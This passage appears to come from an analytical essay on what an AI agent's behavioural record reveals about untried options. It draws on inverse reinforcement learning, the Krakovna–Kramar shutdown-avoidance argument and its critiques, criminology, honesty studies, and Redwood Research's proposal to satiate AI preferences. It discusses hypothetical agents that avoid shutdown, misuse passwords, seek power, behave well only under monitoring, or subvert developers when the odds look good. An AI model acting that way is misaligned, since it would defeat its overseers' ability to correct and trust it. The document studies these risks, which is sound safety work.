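The forecast for BART as a whole was 12.3%, and the outcome was 6.8%. Almost all of the error came from overpredicting how many people would walk to the station. The forecast implied nearly fifty walkers in the sample, twelve times the four who actually walked.

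The forecast is famous for a much closer pair of numbers. In ACCESS Magazine (2002), McFadden writes that the official forecast gave BART about 15% of work trips, his team predicted 6.3%, and the railway carried 6.2%. His figures match a second calculation in Train's paper, which removed the four walkers from the sample and walking to BART from everyone's options. That is a fair way to test the rest of the model, but Train did this after seeing the results, and a planner in 1973 would not have known which option to leave out. McFadden concedes that the team was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons", because it overestimated how far people would walk to public transport.

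Train considers three explanations for the error. One is a well-known flaw in the formula. The ratio between the probabilities of two options depends only on their own scores, so adding another option never changes it. This property makes it easy to add a new railway to the model, but it can also give absurd results. Suppose half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus, and then a blue bus is added that is identical except for its colour. The formula keeps the car and the red bus equal, and it must also treat the two buses as equal, so it predicts a third of commuters for each. That would mean a third of the drivers had switched to the bus just because some buses were now blue. In reality, about half of commuters would keep driving, and the bus passengers would divide between the two colours.

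Bierlaire's *Nested logit* presents the usual remedy, which is to group similar options. Train tried two such models, in which people first choose between driving alone, sharing a car and public transport, and then choose a kind of public transport. The original model had overestimated public transport as a whole by 37%. The grouped models still overestimated it by 35% and 22%, so the flaw in the formula was probably not the main cause of the error.

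Another possibility is that walking to BART had some important attribute that no earlier way of travelling had. Train writes that nobody could have estimated the value of such an attribute from data collected before BART opened, which is the first premise applied to transport. He found no significant difference in how people valued minutes of riding, waiting or walking for trains and buses. But when he refitted the model to choices made after BART opened, the constant for walking to BART was significantly lower than the one for walking to a bus. He doesn't identify the unmeasured factor that put people off.

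The remaining explanation is bad data. The analysts had calculated walking times from a plan of the 1980 bus network, which had more lines than existed in 1975, so the walks to bus stops in their data were too short. Train thinks this may explain why the model overestimated bus travel, though he calls his conclusions tentative.

The test partly supports forecasting from attributes. The forecasts were close for people who reached the station by car or bus, whose trips combined familiar elements in a new way. They were badly wrong for people who were expected to walk, and the data from before the opening gave no way to tell the two cases apart. McFadden adds that economists have since learned to describe new products better by asking people what they would choose in hypothetical situations.

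### Options that were available but unnoticed

*Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2012) shows that an agent can pass over an available option without rejecting it, because she may not have noticed it. The test used so far, that she could have taken the option and took something else, is therefore not enough to establish rejection. For example, someone who searches the web for a product may look only at the first page of results and pick the best item there. If the product she would have liked most is on page two, she has not rejected it, even though she could have clicked through to it. If an observer may assume anything about what she noticed, her choices reveal nothing about her preferences, because she might have noticed only the thing she took.

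The three economists recover some information by making the modest assumption that removing an option a person hasn't noticed does not change what she does notice. Suppose a woman buying a bicycle visits only the shop with the most models, or the nearer shop if there is a tie. The distant shop has three models and the nearer one has two, so she goes to the distant shop and buys model x. If that shop had not stocked model y, the two shops would have tied, and she would have bought model z at the nearer one. Removing y changes her choice even though she never chose y, so by the assumption she must have noticed y when it was there. Since she bought x, she prefers x to y.

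She also bought x when z was available, and would buy z when x was available. These choices violate the weak axiom, but she may have a stable ranking and never have looked at both bicycles on the same day. An observer who assumed she had considered every available bicycle would call her irrational.

AI agents raise the same difficulty. Suppose the file-tidying agent has permission to extend its own running time but has never done so. An auditor who followed Samuelson would conclude that the agent prefers not to extend it, but the agent may never have considered the option. The auditor could withdraw the permission and see whether the agent works differently. If it does, and the assumption about attention holds, the agent had taken the permission into account and preferred what it was doing. If nothing changes, the auditor still can't tell whether the agent rejected the option or never noticed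 it.

The assumption may also fail for a language model. Withdrawing a permission usually means deleting a line from the model's input, and a change in wording alone can change its outputs. To control for this, the auditor would need to compare the results with those from deleting an irrelevant line of similar length.

Because an agent's attention is limited, its choices reveal only how it ranks the options that were available and that it considered. There are usually fewer of these than its list of permissions suggests.

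### When extrapolation is justified

An observer can justifiably use an agent's past choices to predict how it will respond to a new option if that option recombines attributes the agent has already traded off. Suppose an agent that buys office supplies has chosen between hundreds of offers that differed in price and delivery time. A new supplier is cheaper than any other the agent has used for that item, but takes a day longer to deliver. If the agent has often accepted an extra day's wait to save that much money, its record is good evidence that it will do so again.

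Now suppose the agent can also spend the budget on more computing power for itself. Its score for an option could be written as V = w₁ × price + w₂ × delay + w₃ × computing power gained. No earlier option offered any computing power, so the last term was always zero, whatever the value of w₃. The agent would have bought the same staplers whether it cared nothing about computing power or cared about it more than anything else. We can therefore infer precise values for w₁ and w₂ from the record, but we can't infer w₃.

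The record of Carlsmith's system with the computing-power button is more useful, because that system traded off computing power against its developers' wishes throughout training. When it first meets a Dolphins fan, the only difference from training is who it is with.

Predictions based on familiar attributes can also fail if the new option has much more of them. The clerk's employer has seen how he treats a petty-cash box that never held more than fifty pounds. The safe also contains the firm's money, but it might hold enough for him to leave his job and never come back. The weight he gives money, estimated from small sums, may not hold for large ones. The value of an attribute can also depend on what accompanies it. A clerk who leaves money alone when his colleagues are in the room, and who is indifferent to being alone in the office, may treat money differently when he is alone with it.

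The hardest part of the condition to check is that nothing else about the new option matters to the agent. Train could show that walking to BART had an unmeasured drawback only because he had data from after BART opened. Before then, it had looked reasonable to assume that walking to BART was like walking to a bus, and that assumption fitted every choice anyone had made. Developers who want to extrapolate to an option they cannot safely offer need other evidence that nothing else about the option matters to the system, such as what they know about how the system was trained.

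## Why observed behaviour leaves an agent's reward function undetermined

Most AI agents act in sequence, and each action changes what they can do next. An agent may open a file because it values the contents themselves, or because they include a password to something else. To predict what the agent will do with a new option, an observer has to work out how much it values each step for its own sake and how much for what the step leads to.

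Researchers usually model such an agent with a *Markov decision process*. At each step the agent is in some state and picks an action, which together determine the probability of each possible next state. The agent collects rewards along the way, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later ones, so that a reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one. Reinforcement learning uses a reward function to find a policy. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, an observer starts with the states, the actions, the probabilities and either the agent's policy or a record of what it did. She assumes that the agent collects as much reward as it can, and infers a reward function that would explain the behaviour.

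In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which presents three algorithms for inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. They found that a large set of reward functions fits any given behaviour. For example, if every state gives the same reward, then every policy is optimal, so a constant reward is consistent with anything an agent might do. To choose among the candidates, they picked the reward function that most sharply separates the observed policy from the alternatives. This gives a usable answer, but the preference for sharp separation comes from the observer, and the agent's behaviour doesn't support it.

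### The locked room

Suppose an agent stands in a corridor with a coin two steps to its right and a locked room three steps to its left. Reward function A gives 1 for picking up the coin. Reward function B gives 1 for picking up the coin and 5 for entering the room. Each reward can be collected only once. The agent knows the door is locked and cannot open it. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, walking straight to the coin is worth 0.9² = 0.81 under either function, and nothing else the agent can do is worth more. An agent with either function therefore walks right, and any number of recordings of this behaviour would fit both functions equally well.

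When someone unlocks the door, the agent with reward A still walks right. The agent with reward B can fetch the coin and then cross to the room, for a discounted return of 0.81 + 5 × 0.9⁷ ≈ 3.20, or enter the room and then come back for the coin, for a discounted return of 5 × 0.9³ + 0.9⁸ ≈ 4.08. The second return is higher, so this agent turns left on its first step.

The 5 was arbitrary, because the earlier recordings would be the same if entering the room were worth 5 million or −5. Even after the door opens, one trip only narrows the value to a range. An agent that goes to the room first values it at more than about 1.5. One that takes the coin first and then goes to the room values it at between 0 and 1.5, and one that dislikes the room never goes in.

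All this depends on the agent having no way in. If a key hung on the corridor wall, an agent with reward B would have a reason to fetch it, and if the agent didn't know the door was locked, it might try the handle. So an AI agent that notices an exposed password and leaves it alone has given better evidence about itself than an agent that never had a password within reach.

### What unlimited data would settle

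In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out how much about an agent's reward function stays ambiguous even with infinite data. One agent they study picks each action with a probability that rises with the action's long-run value. This is the logit formula from the BART forecast, with long-run value in place of the score V. Because this agent takes every available action some of the time, it reveals more about its reward function than a perfect agent would.

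Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. *Potential shaping* adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount factor and Φ assigns any number to each state. Over a sequence of moves, the additions cancel except for a term that depends only on the starting state, so the best policy stays the same in every environment. Raising the reward for one result of an action and lowering it for another also leaves behaviour unchanged if the average stays the same. For example, an agent that pulls a lever for an even chance of 10 or nothing behaves the same as one that gets 5 every time, though their behaviour may differ if the odds change.

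Observed behaviour doesn't constrain the reward for any move the agent can never reach, and the locked room is one example. This holds even if the observer learns the exact total reward of every path the agent could take from its starting point. Comparisons between short clips of behaviour constrain the reward more, because some clips can begin inside the room, although none can show the agent walking through a locked door. But a preference between such clips answers a hypothetical question, and that answer may differ from what the agent would do.

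We learn more about an agent's reward function from an option it could have taken but didn't than from one it never had. Skalse and colleagues show that if a perfect agent could have visited a state but didn't, the reward there can vary greatly, but it can't be high enough to have made going there worthwhile. The agent's behaviour puts no such limit on the reward in states it couldn't reach.

Someone who only wants a robot to copy the agent in the locked corridor can use either A or B, since both send it to the coin. The choice matters when the environment changes. Skalse and colleagues conclude that if the new environment makes very different states reachable, the learnt reward there will mostly reflect the *inductive bias* of the learning algorithm, which is its tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

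Smaller changes can provably be just as bad. For any choice of numbers, one for each action whose effects differ between the old and new environments, some reward function fits all the old behaviour and gives those actions exactly those average rewards in the new environment. The proof requires rewards that depend on the state an action leads to. If rewards depend only on the current state and the action, this problem disappears, but the old behaviour still doesn't determine the rewards in unreachable rooms.

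Recent papers extend these results to other settings, where behaviour still leaves the reward function undetermined. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers continuous states and actions, and finds that an observer can identify rewards only up to potential shaping and changes to the rewards for events that the agent's policy never produces. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) considers a player who responds to another player's strategy. It seeks only a reward that predicts those responses, and shows that watching one fixed pair of strategies can be too little even for that. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds assumptions, including that rewards change only rarely over time. Such assumptions narrow the set of possible rewards, but they can be wrong. In the corridor, an observer who assumed that the agent values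 very few things would choose A over B because A contains only one reward, and she would be just as confident if B were true.

### Which extra environments help

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, asked what further observations would determine the reward function of an agent that chooses partly at random. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The probabilities of the k actions in each state must add up to 1, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers. For 10 states and 4 actions, that makes 30 known numbers for 40 unknown rewards. The ten missing numbers correspond to the long-run values of the ten states. For any choice of these values, exactly one reward function matches both the values and the behaviour.

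An observer can learn more by watching a second agent that has the same rewards but either acts in an environment where the actions have different outcomes or has a different discount factor. Comparing the two policies gives 40 equations for 20 unknown long-run values. If the environments differ enough, these equations determine the reward function up to a constant added to every reward, which doesn't affect behaviour. The 2026 survey reports a related proof that sufficiently varied environments allow correct predictions in a new one even if part of the reward stays unknown.

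However, the theorem assumes that the observer knows what the agent does in every state. Cao and colleagues also point out that the observer learns nothing about the rewards of states the agent cannot reach. If the door to the room is locked, watching the agent in two corridors of different shapes tells the observer no more about the room's reward than watching it in one. Similarly, developers could test an agent in a hundred varied sandboxes and still learn nothing about how it values having money if it never has money in any of them.

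*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) lets the experimenter design the environment. The experimenter puts the agent in a state where it can either stay permanently or leave for a neutral state with reward 0, and adds a known bonus or penalty for staying. If the agent stays, the state's own reward plus this adjustment must be at least 0. If it leaves, the sum must be at most 0. The experimenter then chooses the next adjustment to halve the remaining range of possible values for the state's own reward.

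Suppose each step in the room is worth 5 to the agent, and the experimenter knows only that the value lies between −12 and 12. With no payment the agent stays, so the value is at least 0. The agent leaves when charged 6 but stays when charged 3 or 4.5, so the value is between 4.5 and 6. After ten tests the range is about 0.02 wide, and the experimenter can test every other state at the same time.

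This identifies the reward function about as well as possible, but the experimenter has to put the agent in the room to do it. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) also considers an experimenter who must choose from a fixed list of environments. She does nearly as well as possible by always running the most informative experiment next. But if a room is shut in every environment on the list, no choice of experiments helps determine the agent's reward for entering it. Developers who rightly leave the most dangerous options out of their tests have a list like that.

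If the observer cannot choose the tasks, Amin and colleagues cannot guarantee that it ever identifies the reward. They prove a limit on how many serious mistakes a machine makes when it tries to act as a person would want, provided that the person demonstrates the right behaviour after each mistake. This guarantee is useful for parking a car, one of their examples, but not for a task in which the first mistake may be irreversible.

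### When the agent may be irrational

The results so far assume that the agent pursues its rewards well, apart from random slips. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe an agent by a reward function and a *planner*, a procedure that turns rewards into behaviour, and point out that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The agent in the corridor may love coins and plan well, hate coins and get every decision exactly backwards, or have no interest in coins and a habit of stepping to the right. Observing it in more environments would not rule out the second possibility, because an agent that hates coins would get its decisions backwards there too.

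Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour does not reveal its reward function. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and the planner. An agent that hates coins and picks the actions its reward function ranks worst behaves just like one that loves coins and plans competently, and its program is hardly longer, since the programmer only needs to add two minus signs. A reward function that favours whatever the agent does takes little more code than a description of its behaviour, and less than a realistic account of what a person wants and how she falls short of it. The argument requires a "reasonable" programming language, and nobody has settled what counts as one. They conclude that the observer needs assumptions about which goals and planners are sensible, and that she cannot get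 these from observation alone.

This ambiguity is a serious problem for machines meant to learn what people want, but a less serious one for predicting an AI system. An agent that loves coins and one that hates coins but always chooses the opposite of what it wants do the same thing behind every door, so the observer doesn't need to tell them apart. She does need to tell the agent that loves coins from one that has a habit of going right, and she can do that safely by moving the coin to the left.

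### Goals compatible with training

Training also leaves an agent's reward function undetermined, because many goals would have led the agent to behave the same way throughout it. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) defines the *training-compatible goal set* as all the reward functions for which the trained agent's action is best in every state visited during training. In the video game CoinRun, the training levels always had a coin at the far end, so the set for an agent trained on them includes both goals that reward reaching the coin and goals that reward reaching the end. Experiments published in 2022 had already distinguished between these two kinds of goal.

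Krakovna and Kramar then suppose that the agent reaches a new state where it can shut down or carry on. If it shuts down, it enters a final state that gives its reward once. Carrying on leads to other new states, some of which the agent can visit repeatedly. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, an agent that revisits a state at every step receives a total discounted reward of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 times that state's reward.

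Suppose an agent's goal gives a reward of 12 for the final state and 1 for the revisitable state on each visit. Shutting down is worth 12 and carrying on is worth 10, so the agent shuts down. Swapping the two rewards makes shutting down worth 1 and carrying on worth 120, so the agent avoids shutdown. Training visited neither state, so both goals fit the training record equally well.

If there are n revisitable states, each goal that leads the agent to shut down has n different swapped versions that lead it to avoid shutdown. The agent therefore avoids shutdown under at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals, which means at least half of them with one such state and at least 99% with 99. The share can be much higher. If the two rewards in the example were random numbers between 0 and 1, the agent would shut down only when the final reward was more than ten times the other, which happens 5%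 of the time.

Changing the reward for new states leaves the training record unchanged only if the agent could not have reached them during training. If it could have reached them and didn't, that choice already limits how valuable those states can be, as Skalse and colleagues' result on unvisited states implies. The argument therefore applies better to options the agent never had than to options it passed over.

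Krakovna and Kramar also assume that the agent learns a goal, and that training picks this goal from the set of compatible goals with equal probability. They assume finitely many states and actions, a high discount factor, no negative rewards, and no way for the agent to get from the new state back to any state from training.

Two of these matter more than they seem to. If both states in the example gave a reward of −1, carrying on would total −10 and shutting down only −1, and swapping the two rewards would change nothing. An office agent that ignored a shutdown notice would probably go back to the kind of work it did in training. *The Veto Variable* (2026) questions whether trained systems fit the model. It notes that the result is a proof rather than an experiment, and cites a warning from Alexander Turner, who led the earlier work behind the theorem, that trained policies do not optimise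 reward.

### Does training choose evenly among compatible goals?

The assumption of equal chances has drawn the most direct criticism. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) describes finding someone's pet albino snake unattended. You could steal it, kill it, use it to scare children or walk away. You have never been in this situation, but the number of options hardly affects the chance that you will walk away, because you already know not to steal. Thorstad objects that the assumption implies an agent trained never to steal goats or garden snakes would be as likely as not to steal the albino snake.

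In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that leading AI systems learn to represent features such as theft, and apply what they have learnt to new cases that share those features. He adds that misgeneralisation becomes rarer as training covers more kinds of situation.

This seems right as a criticism of the equal chances. The swap treats the reward of each state as a separate number that training could have set to anything. But in a neural network, the same weights produce the responses to many situations, so a goal that makes an arbitrary exception for one new state may be much harder to learn than one without it. Suppose training were k times as likely to produce each shutdown-accepting goal as each of its n swapped partners. The chance of accepting shutdown could then be as high as k/(k + n), and the theorem puts no limit on k. With 99 revisitable states,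 the maximum chance is 1% for k = 1 but over 99% for k = 10,000.

Defenders of the theorem can reply that the bias could also favour avoiding shutdown. Without the assumption of equal chances, the proof no longer shows that the agent will probably avoid shutdown, but this doesn't show that it will probably comply. Showing that would require finding out which features of the new situation the network responds to. In the snake example, the decisive feature, theft, is familiar. A request to shut down permanently may share one feature with thousands of instructions the agent has followed and another with thousands of obstacles it has learnt to get around. If following instructions never conflicted with finishing the task during training, both ways of generalising are consistent with the agent's behaviour in training.

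Thorstad accepts that current training may give systems little experience of shutdown requests or catastrophic risks, and that including plenty of both would make them safer, but he denies that the theorem supports either point. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) addresses the same uncertainty but starts with an agent that does not resist shutdown and examines how fragile that behaviour is.

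Thorstad suggests sending an agent many shutdown requests during training, and each response rules out some of the goals compatible with its earlier behaviour. When an option is too dangerous to offer, developers have to rely on how the agent treats things that resemble the option, and on the agent's network treating the two as similar.

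## What a clean record shows when opportunities were rare

If a clerk never had the key to the safe, his employer learns nothing about him from his never having robbed it. Most records are less extreme. A colleague might leave the key on a desk now and then, without the employer knowing how often. How much she can conclude from ten years without a theft then depends on how many chances the clerk is likely to have had.

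### The arithmetic of a clean record

Suppose there are two kinds of clerk. A thief takes any opportunity to steal, and an honest clerk never steals. Let p be the probability, before the record begins, that the employer has hired a thief. Let q be the chance of an opportunity on any given day and n the number of days without a theft. A thief stays clean for n days only if no opportunity comes up, which has probability (1 − q)ⁿ, while an honest clerk is certain to stay clean. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a clerk with this record is a thief is

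p(1 − q)ⁿ / [p(1 − q)ⁿ + 1 − p]

If the employer starts with p = 10%, the results are:

| Chance of an opportunity each day (q) | Probability of a thief after 100 clean days | Clean days needed to reach 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3.9% | 239 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.9% | about 24,000 |
| 0 | 10% | no number is enough |

When q is small, (1 − q)ⁿ is close to e^(−qn), so the length of the record matters only through qn, the expected number of opportunities. A clean record over 100 days with a 1-in-100 daily chance of an opportunity is about as informative as one over 10,000 days with a 1-in-10,000 daily chance, because the expected number of opportunities is one in both cases.

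Often the employer doesn't know q either. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that chances to steal come up one day in a hundred and that they never come up at all. After 100 clean days, she should put the probability that the employee is a thief at 7.1%. However long the record gets, that probability never falls below about 5.3%, because a thief who never gets a chance to steal will always have a clean record.

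The formula assumes that a thief takes every opportunity and that the employer detects every theft. If a thief takes only one opportunity in ten and she notices only half of his thefts, a 1-in-100 daily chance of an opportunity becomes a 1-in-2,000 daily chance of a theft she knows about. A hundred clean days then lower her estimate of the chance that the clerk is a thief from 10% to 9.6%. The formula also treats the clerk's character as fixed, although holding power may change people, and it treats all opportunities as alike, which criminologists and psychologists have studied.

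### Opportunity and crime

In 1979 Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson shifted criminologists' attention from offenders' traits to the situations that make crime possible. In their theory, summarised in Simply Psychology's *Routine Activities Theory*, a crime requires a motivated offender, a suitable target and the absence of a capable guardian at the same time. Crime can therefore rise even if nobody becomes more inclined to commit it.

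Cohen and Felson used the theory to explain why crime rose in the United States between 1960 and 1975, while poverty and several other supposed causes of crime were declining. More women were going out to work or college, which left more homes empty during the day. The share of households with nobody home at 8 a.m. rose by almost half between 1960 and 1971. Daytime burglaries of homes rose from 16% of all burglaries in 1960 to 33% in 1975, while burglaries of commercial buildings fell from 60% to 36%. These figures fit the theory but can't establish it, because much else changed in those fifteen years.

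Ronald Clarke, a British criminologist, developed *situational crime prevention*, which tries to make particular crimes harder, riskier or less rewarding without reforming offenders. One of his clearest examples was an unintended effect of a West German policy. In 1980 the country began to fine motorcyclists on the spot for riding without a helmet. People who steal a motorcycle on impulse rarely have a helmet with them, so they now stood out. Clarke and two colleagues reported in 1989 that motorcycle thefts had fallen from about 153,000 in 1980 to about 54,000 in 1986. Car thefts rose only from about 64,000 to 70,000 in that time, so most of the people who would have stolen motorcycles cannot have switched to cars.

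A man who would have stolen a motorcycle in 1979 but had stolen none by 1986 was probably no more honest than before. His clean record depended on the fines, so it would have been a mistake to use it to predict how he would behave after their repeal. The same applies to an AI agent whose record depends on restrictions that its developers plan to lift.

In *A General Theory of Crime* (1990), Michael Gottfredson and Travis Hirschi accept that a crime needs an opportunity, but they think that ordinary opportunities are plentiful and that people differ mainly in self-control. These differences form in childhood and stay fairly stable afterwards. On this view, q is high for everyday offences, so a long clean record is good evidence of self-control, and the same trait should also govern offences the person has never had a chance to commit.

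The two views conflict less than they seem to, since one mainly explains when and where crimes happen and the other who commits them. Markowitz and Levine (2021), in *It's the Situation and Your Disposition*, argue that the effects of personality and situation on cheating may not be simply additive. In the formula they aren't, because a clerk steals only if he has both the wish and the opportunity. But Gottfredson and Hirschi's view would help predict behavior with untried options only if good conduct in one setting predicts good conduct in a different one.

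### Does honesty carry over?

In the 1920s the psychologist Mark May tested 245 pupils at a public school in Manhattan. Time magazine reported that 3% of the children cheated even when teachers watched closely enough to make cheating practically impossible. When the teachers left the room or stopped paying attention, the cheaters passed notes. If the school had kept records only from closely watched examinations, almost every pupil would have had a clean record.

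May and Hugh Hartshorne, a professor of religious education, then directed a much larger project. It ran from 1925 to 1930, and John D. Rockefeller paid for it (Fairchild, 2006). American schools were teaching honesty and loyalty as general traits that a child would carry from the classroom into the rest of life, and Hartshorne and May wanted to measure whether children behaved that way. They gave thousands of schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie or steal when it seemed no one was watching. In one kind of test, they collected the children's papers, secretly recorded the answers, and handed the papers back for the children to mark themselves. They then compared the marked papers with their records to find any answers a child had changed.

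Children's honesty in one situation correlated at only about 0.2 with their honesty in another. If half the children cheat in each of two settings, a correlation of 0.2 means that a child who was honest in one setting has a 40% chance of cheating in the other, compared with 60% for a child who cheated.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* distinguishes stability, which means behaving the same way when the same kind of situation recurs, from behaving the same way across different situations. A person may reliably drink in moderation at restaurants but drink too much at parties. An AI agent's record can establish stability, but to predict what the agent will do with an untried option, developers need to know whether its good conduct extends to different situations. A record of one kind of work may provide no evidence of this.

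Defenders of character traits reply that single acts are a poor measure of anything. *The Person-Situation Debate*, a textbook chapter, argues that a person's average behaviour is more predictable than what she does on one occasion, because variations around the average tend to cancel out. This is right, and the gain can be large. If any two tests correlate at 0.2, a child's average over ten tests correlates at about 0.71 with her average over ten more. But her ten-test average correlates at only about 0.38 with what she does in one new test. Even if Hartshorne and May had tested her in an unlimited number of settings, that figure would have risen only to about 0.45.

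Developers who worry about a particular untried option have to predict the result of a single new test. They may do better than these figures suggest if the new option closely resembles some of the old ones. May told a conference in Chicago in 1928 that habits are specific and carry over only to situations that share elements with the old one. The BART forecasts succeeded under much the same condition. The correlation of 0.2 comes from American schoolchildren of the 1920s, and language models may be more or less consistent than those children were.

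### When the temptation is larger

We might expect conduct to get worse as temptation grows, for instance when the clerk moves from the petty cash to the safe. Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues tested this in *Civic honesty around the globe* (2019) by handing in 17,303 supposedly lost wallets in 355 cities across 40 countries.

Research assistants walked up to counters in places such as banks, hotels, post offices, museums and police stations, and gave an employee a wallet. Each assistant claimed to have found it around the corner, asked the employee to take care of it, and left in a hurry. The wallet was a transparent case holding a key, a grocery list and three business cards with the supposed owner's name and email address. Some also held local currency worth $13.45. The researchers counted how many employees emailed the owner within 100 days.

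Employees reported 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with money. The rate was higher with money in 38 of the 40 countries, and money did not lower it by a statistically significant amount in any country. In the United States, Britain and Poland, the researchers also tried wallets with $94.15. Employees there reported 46% of the wallets without money, 61% of those with the smaller sum and 72% of those with the larger one.

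Fear of punishment doesn't seem to explain this, since neither security cameras nor other people in the room meaningfully changed the effect of the money. The employees also didn't keep the cash from the wallets they reported. When the researchers collected a subset of the wallets, they got back more than 98% of the money.

Cohn and colleagues explain the result by proposing that people weigh the money and the effort of writing an email against concern for the owner and reluctance to see themselves as thieves. The key helped separate the last two motives because it was valuable only to the owner. Employees were 9.2 percentage points more likely to report a wallet with money and a key than one with the same money and no key, which suggests they cared about the owner. In surveys, people rated keeping a wallet as more like stealing when it held more money, but the key made no reliable difference.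 Extra money therefore increased both the gain from keeping the wallet and the discomfort of doing so, and the discomfort apparently increased more.

Most people did not predict this. When the researchers asked 299 members of the public to predict the American results, 64% expected the reporting rate to fall as the sum rose, and 18% expected it to rise. Among 279 leading academic economists, 49% expected a fall and 29% a rise. This is a reason to distrust confident guesses, in either direction, about how an AI system will behave when the stakes are higher.

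The experiment is a limited guide to the clerk's safe. At the highest stakes tested, $94, 28% of employees still didn't write to the owner. That sum doesn't change anyone's life, and the relation could reverse at one that does. An employee who ignored an empty wallet was also more likely to be lazy than dishonest, so part of the rise may reflect people making an effort once it mattered more. Each employee received only one wallet, so the averages can't show whether the same person would have treated two sums differently.

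A larger opportunity may make it clearer to an AI system that an action is forbidden. An agent that rounds a small expense in its own favour might refuse to move a million dollars, because only the transfer looks like theft. Developers would have to test whether a given model works this way, but they can't assume that it will behave worst when it has the biggest opportunity.

### Counting opportunities in an AI record

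AI companies can easily count how many tasks an agent has completed without incident. To learn anything from that number about a particular kind of misconduct, they also need to know how many of those tasks gave the agent a real option to engage in it. The option was real only if the agent had access to it, was able to carry it out, and had some awareness of it.

Suppose an office agent completes a million tasks and never misuses a password. In 2,000 of the tasks, the files it could reach included a password. In 300 it opened the file, and in 40 its written reasoning mentioned that the password would work on another system. Based on all million tasks, its developers can be 95% confident that the misuse rate is below about 3 in a million. But if they count only the 40 cases in which the agent is known to have noticed the opportunity, they can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about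 7%.

The agent may have noticed more passwords than it mentioned, so 40 could be too low. But if thirty of the cases came from copies of one template, the agent faced nearly the same choice thirty times, and 40 overstates the evidence. Developers would also want to know whether the agent thought anyone was watching. Forty refusals under obvious monitoring, like good behavior in a well-supervised examination at May's school, are weak evidence of what would happen without supervision.

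It helps to count each kind of opportunity separately. Forty chances to use an exposed password don't count as even one chance for the agent to copy itself to another machine, and Hartshorne and May's results are a reason not to add such counts together. Developers can raise a count by planting opportunities, as they do in many AI safety tests, but the count stays at zero for options too dangerous to offer.

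### Reducing the motive

Clarke's approach to crime works by removing opportunities. Developers sometimes can't do this with AI agents without giving up the work the agents are there to do. An agent that does research too difficult for people to check will have chances to cut corners, however closely its developers watch it. Of the three elements in Cohen and Felson's theory, only the motive is then left for developers to change.

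*The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes that developers find out which of an AI's unintended preferences take little to satisfy, then satisfy them as long as they don't catch the AI undermining their control. It compares such preferences to hunger. Being hungry doesn't make someone a bad person, but almost anyone would steal if that were the only way to eat, so stable societies try to make sure people can eat without stealing.

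The main example is an AI that has come to want high scores for their own sake, as a side effect of training. Developers could give it the top score after every task, and even compute the matching update to its weights, without deploying the updated weights. This would satisfy an AI that cared only about the score, or only about the update, but not one that wanted to influence the deployed model, which could be dangerous to satisfy.

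To set the payment, developers give the AI a real task and a choice between a guaranteed payment S and a 99% chance of whatever cheap outcome it wants most, with a neutral outcome otherwise. They adjust S until the AI is roughly indifferent, and repeat this for different kinds of task. Then they pay S throughout deployment, with an optional bonus for good work.

Suppose the AI values its favourite easily satisfied outcome at 1 and the neutral outcome, which it also gets if it is caught misbehaving, at 0. Then S is worth 0.99. If the AI has only easily satisfied preferences and trusts the developers to deliver S, it gains by subverting them only if it rates its chance of success above 99%. If it expects them to deliver only half the time, the threshold drops to about 50%. An AI that got 0.2 from honest work would take the risk if it rated its chance of success above 20%. The proposal therefore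 depends heavily on the AI trusting the developers, and Redwood Research recommends that developers keep their promises even in experiments.

The offers can also reveal latent preferences, because they give the AI low-stakes options it never had before and so a chance to act on preferences it had no earlier occasion to show. This doesn't work for every preference. If an AI wants its weights stored permanently, developers can't honestly offer it that choice a hundred times, because in the end they either store the weights or don't. They have to ask it hypothetical questions instead. Asking has its own problems. When the proposal's author tried the procedure on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the model generally denied having preferences of its own. In one of two trials it reluctantly chose a $50 charity donation, which the author paid.

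Redwood Research concedes that a satisfied AI may become lazy, which developers can test for, or overrate its chances of success. A more serious weakness it concedes is that the AI may also have ambitious goals that developers can't easily satisfy. If easily satisfied preferences made up 90% of an AI's unintended motivation and a wish for power the other 10%, satisfying the 90% could leave the wish for power driving its behavior, although the AI would still risk losing what developers give it if they caught it. The proposal is therefore most attractive when a system is too weak to seize control and developers already have some evidence that it doesn't want to.

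Payment also makes the record harder to interpret, because developers lose natural examples of misconduct to study. Suppose an agent would take every opportunity if unpaid, but takes only one in a hundred while the payments continue. If an opportunity comes up on one day in a hundred, then 100 clean days lower the probability that the developers have such an agent from 10% to 9.9%, the same drop as if the agent took every opportunity but one came up only on one day in 10,000. If the developers then stopped paying, the agent would go back to taking every opportunity, and they would have had almost no warning from its clean record.

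## Whether a system has preferences about options it has never represented

The clean-record calculation assumed that each clerk was either a thief or honest from his first day, before he had seen a key. The strong form of the third premise similarly assumes that AI systems already have tendencies about options they have never had. This is easy to accept if the system has at least considered the option, but harder if the option has never come up in its processing, like the file-tidying agent's chance to lengthen its own running time.

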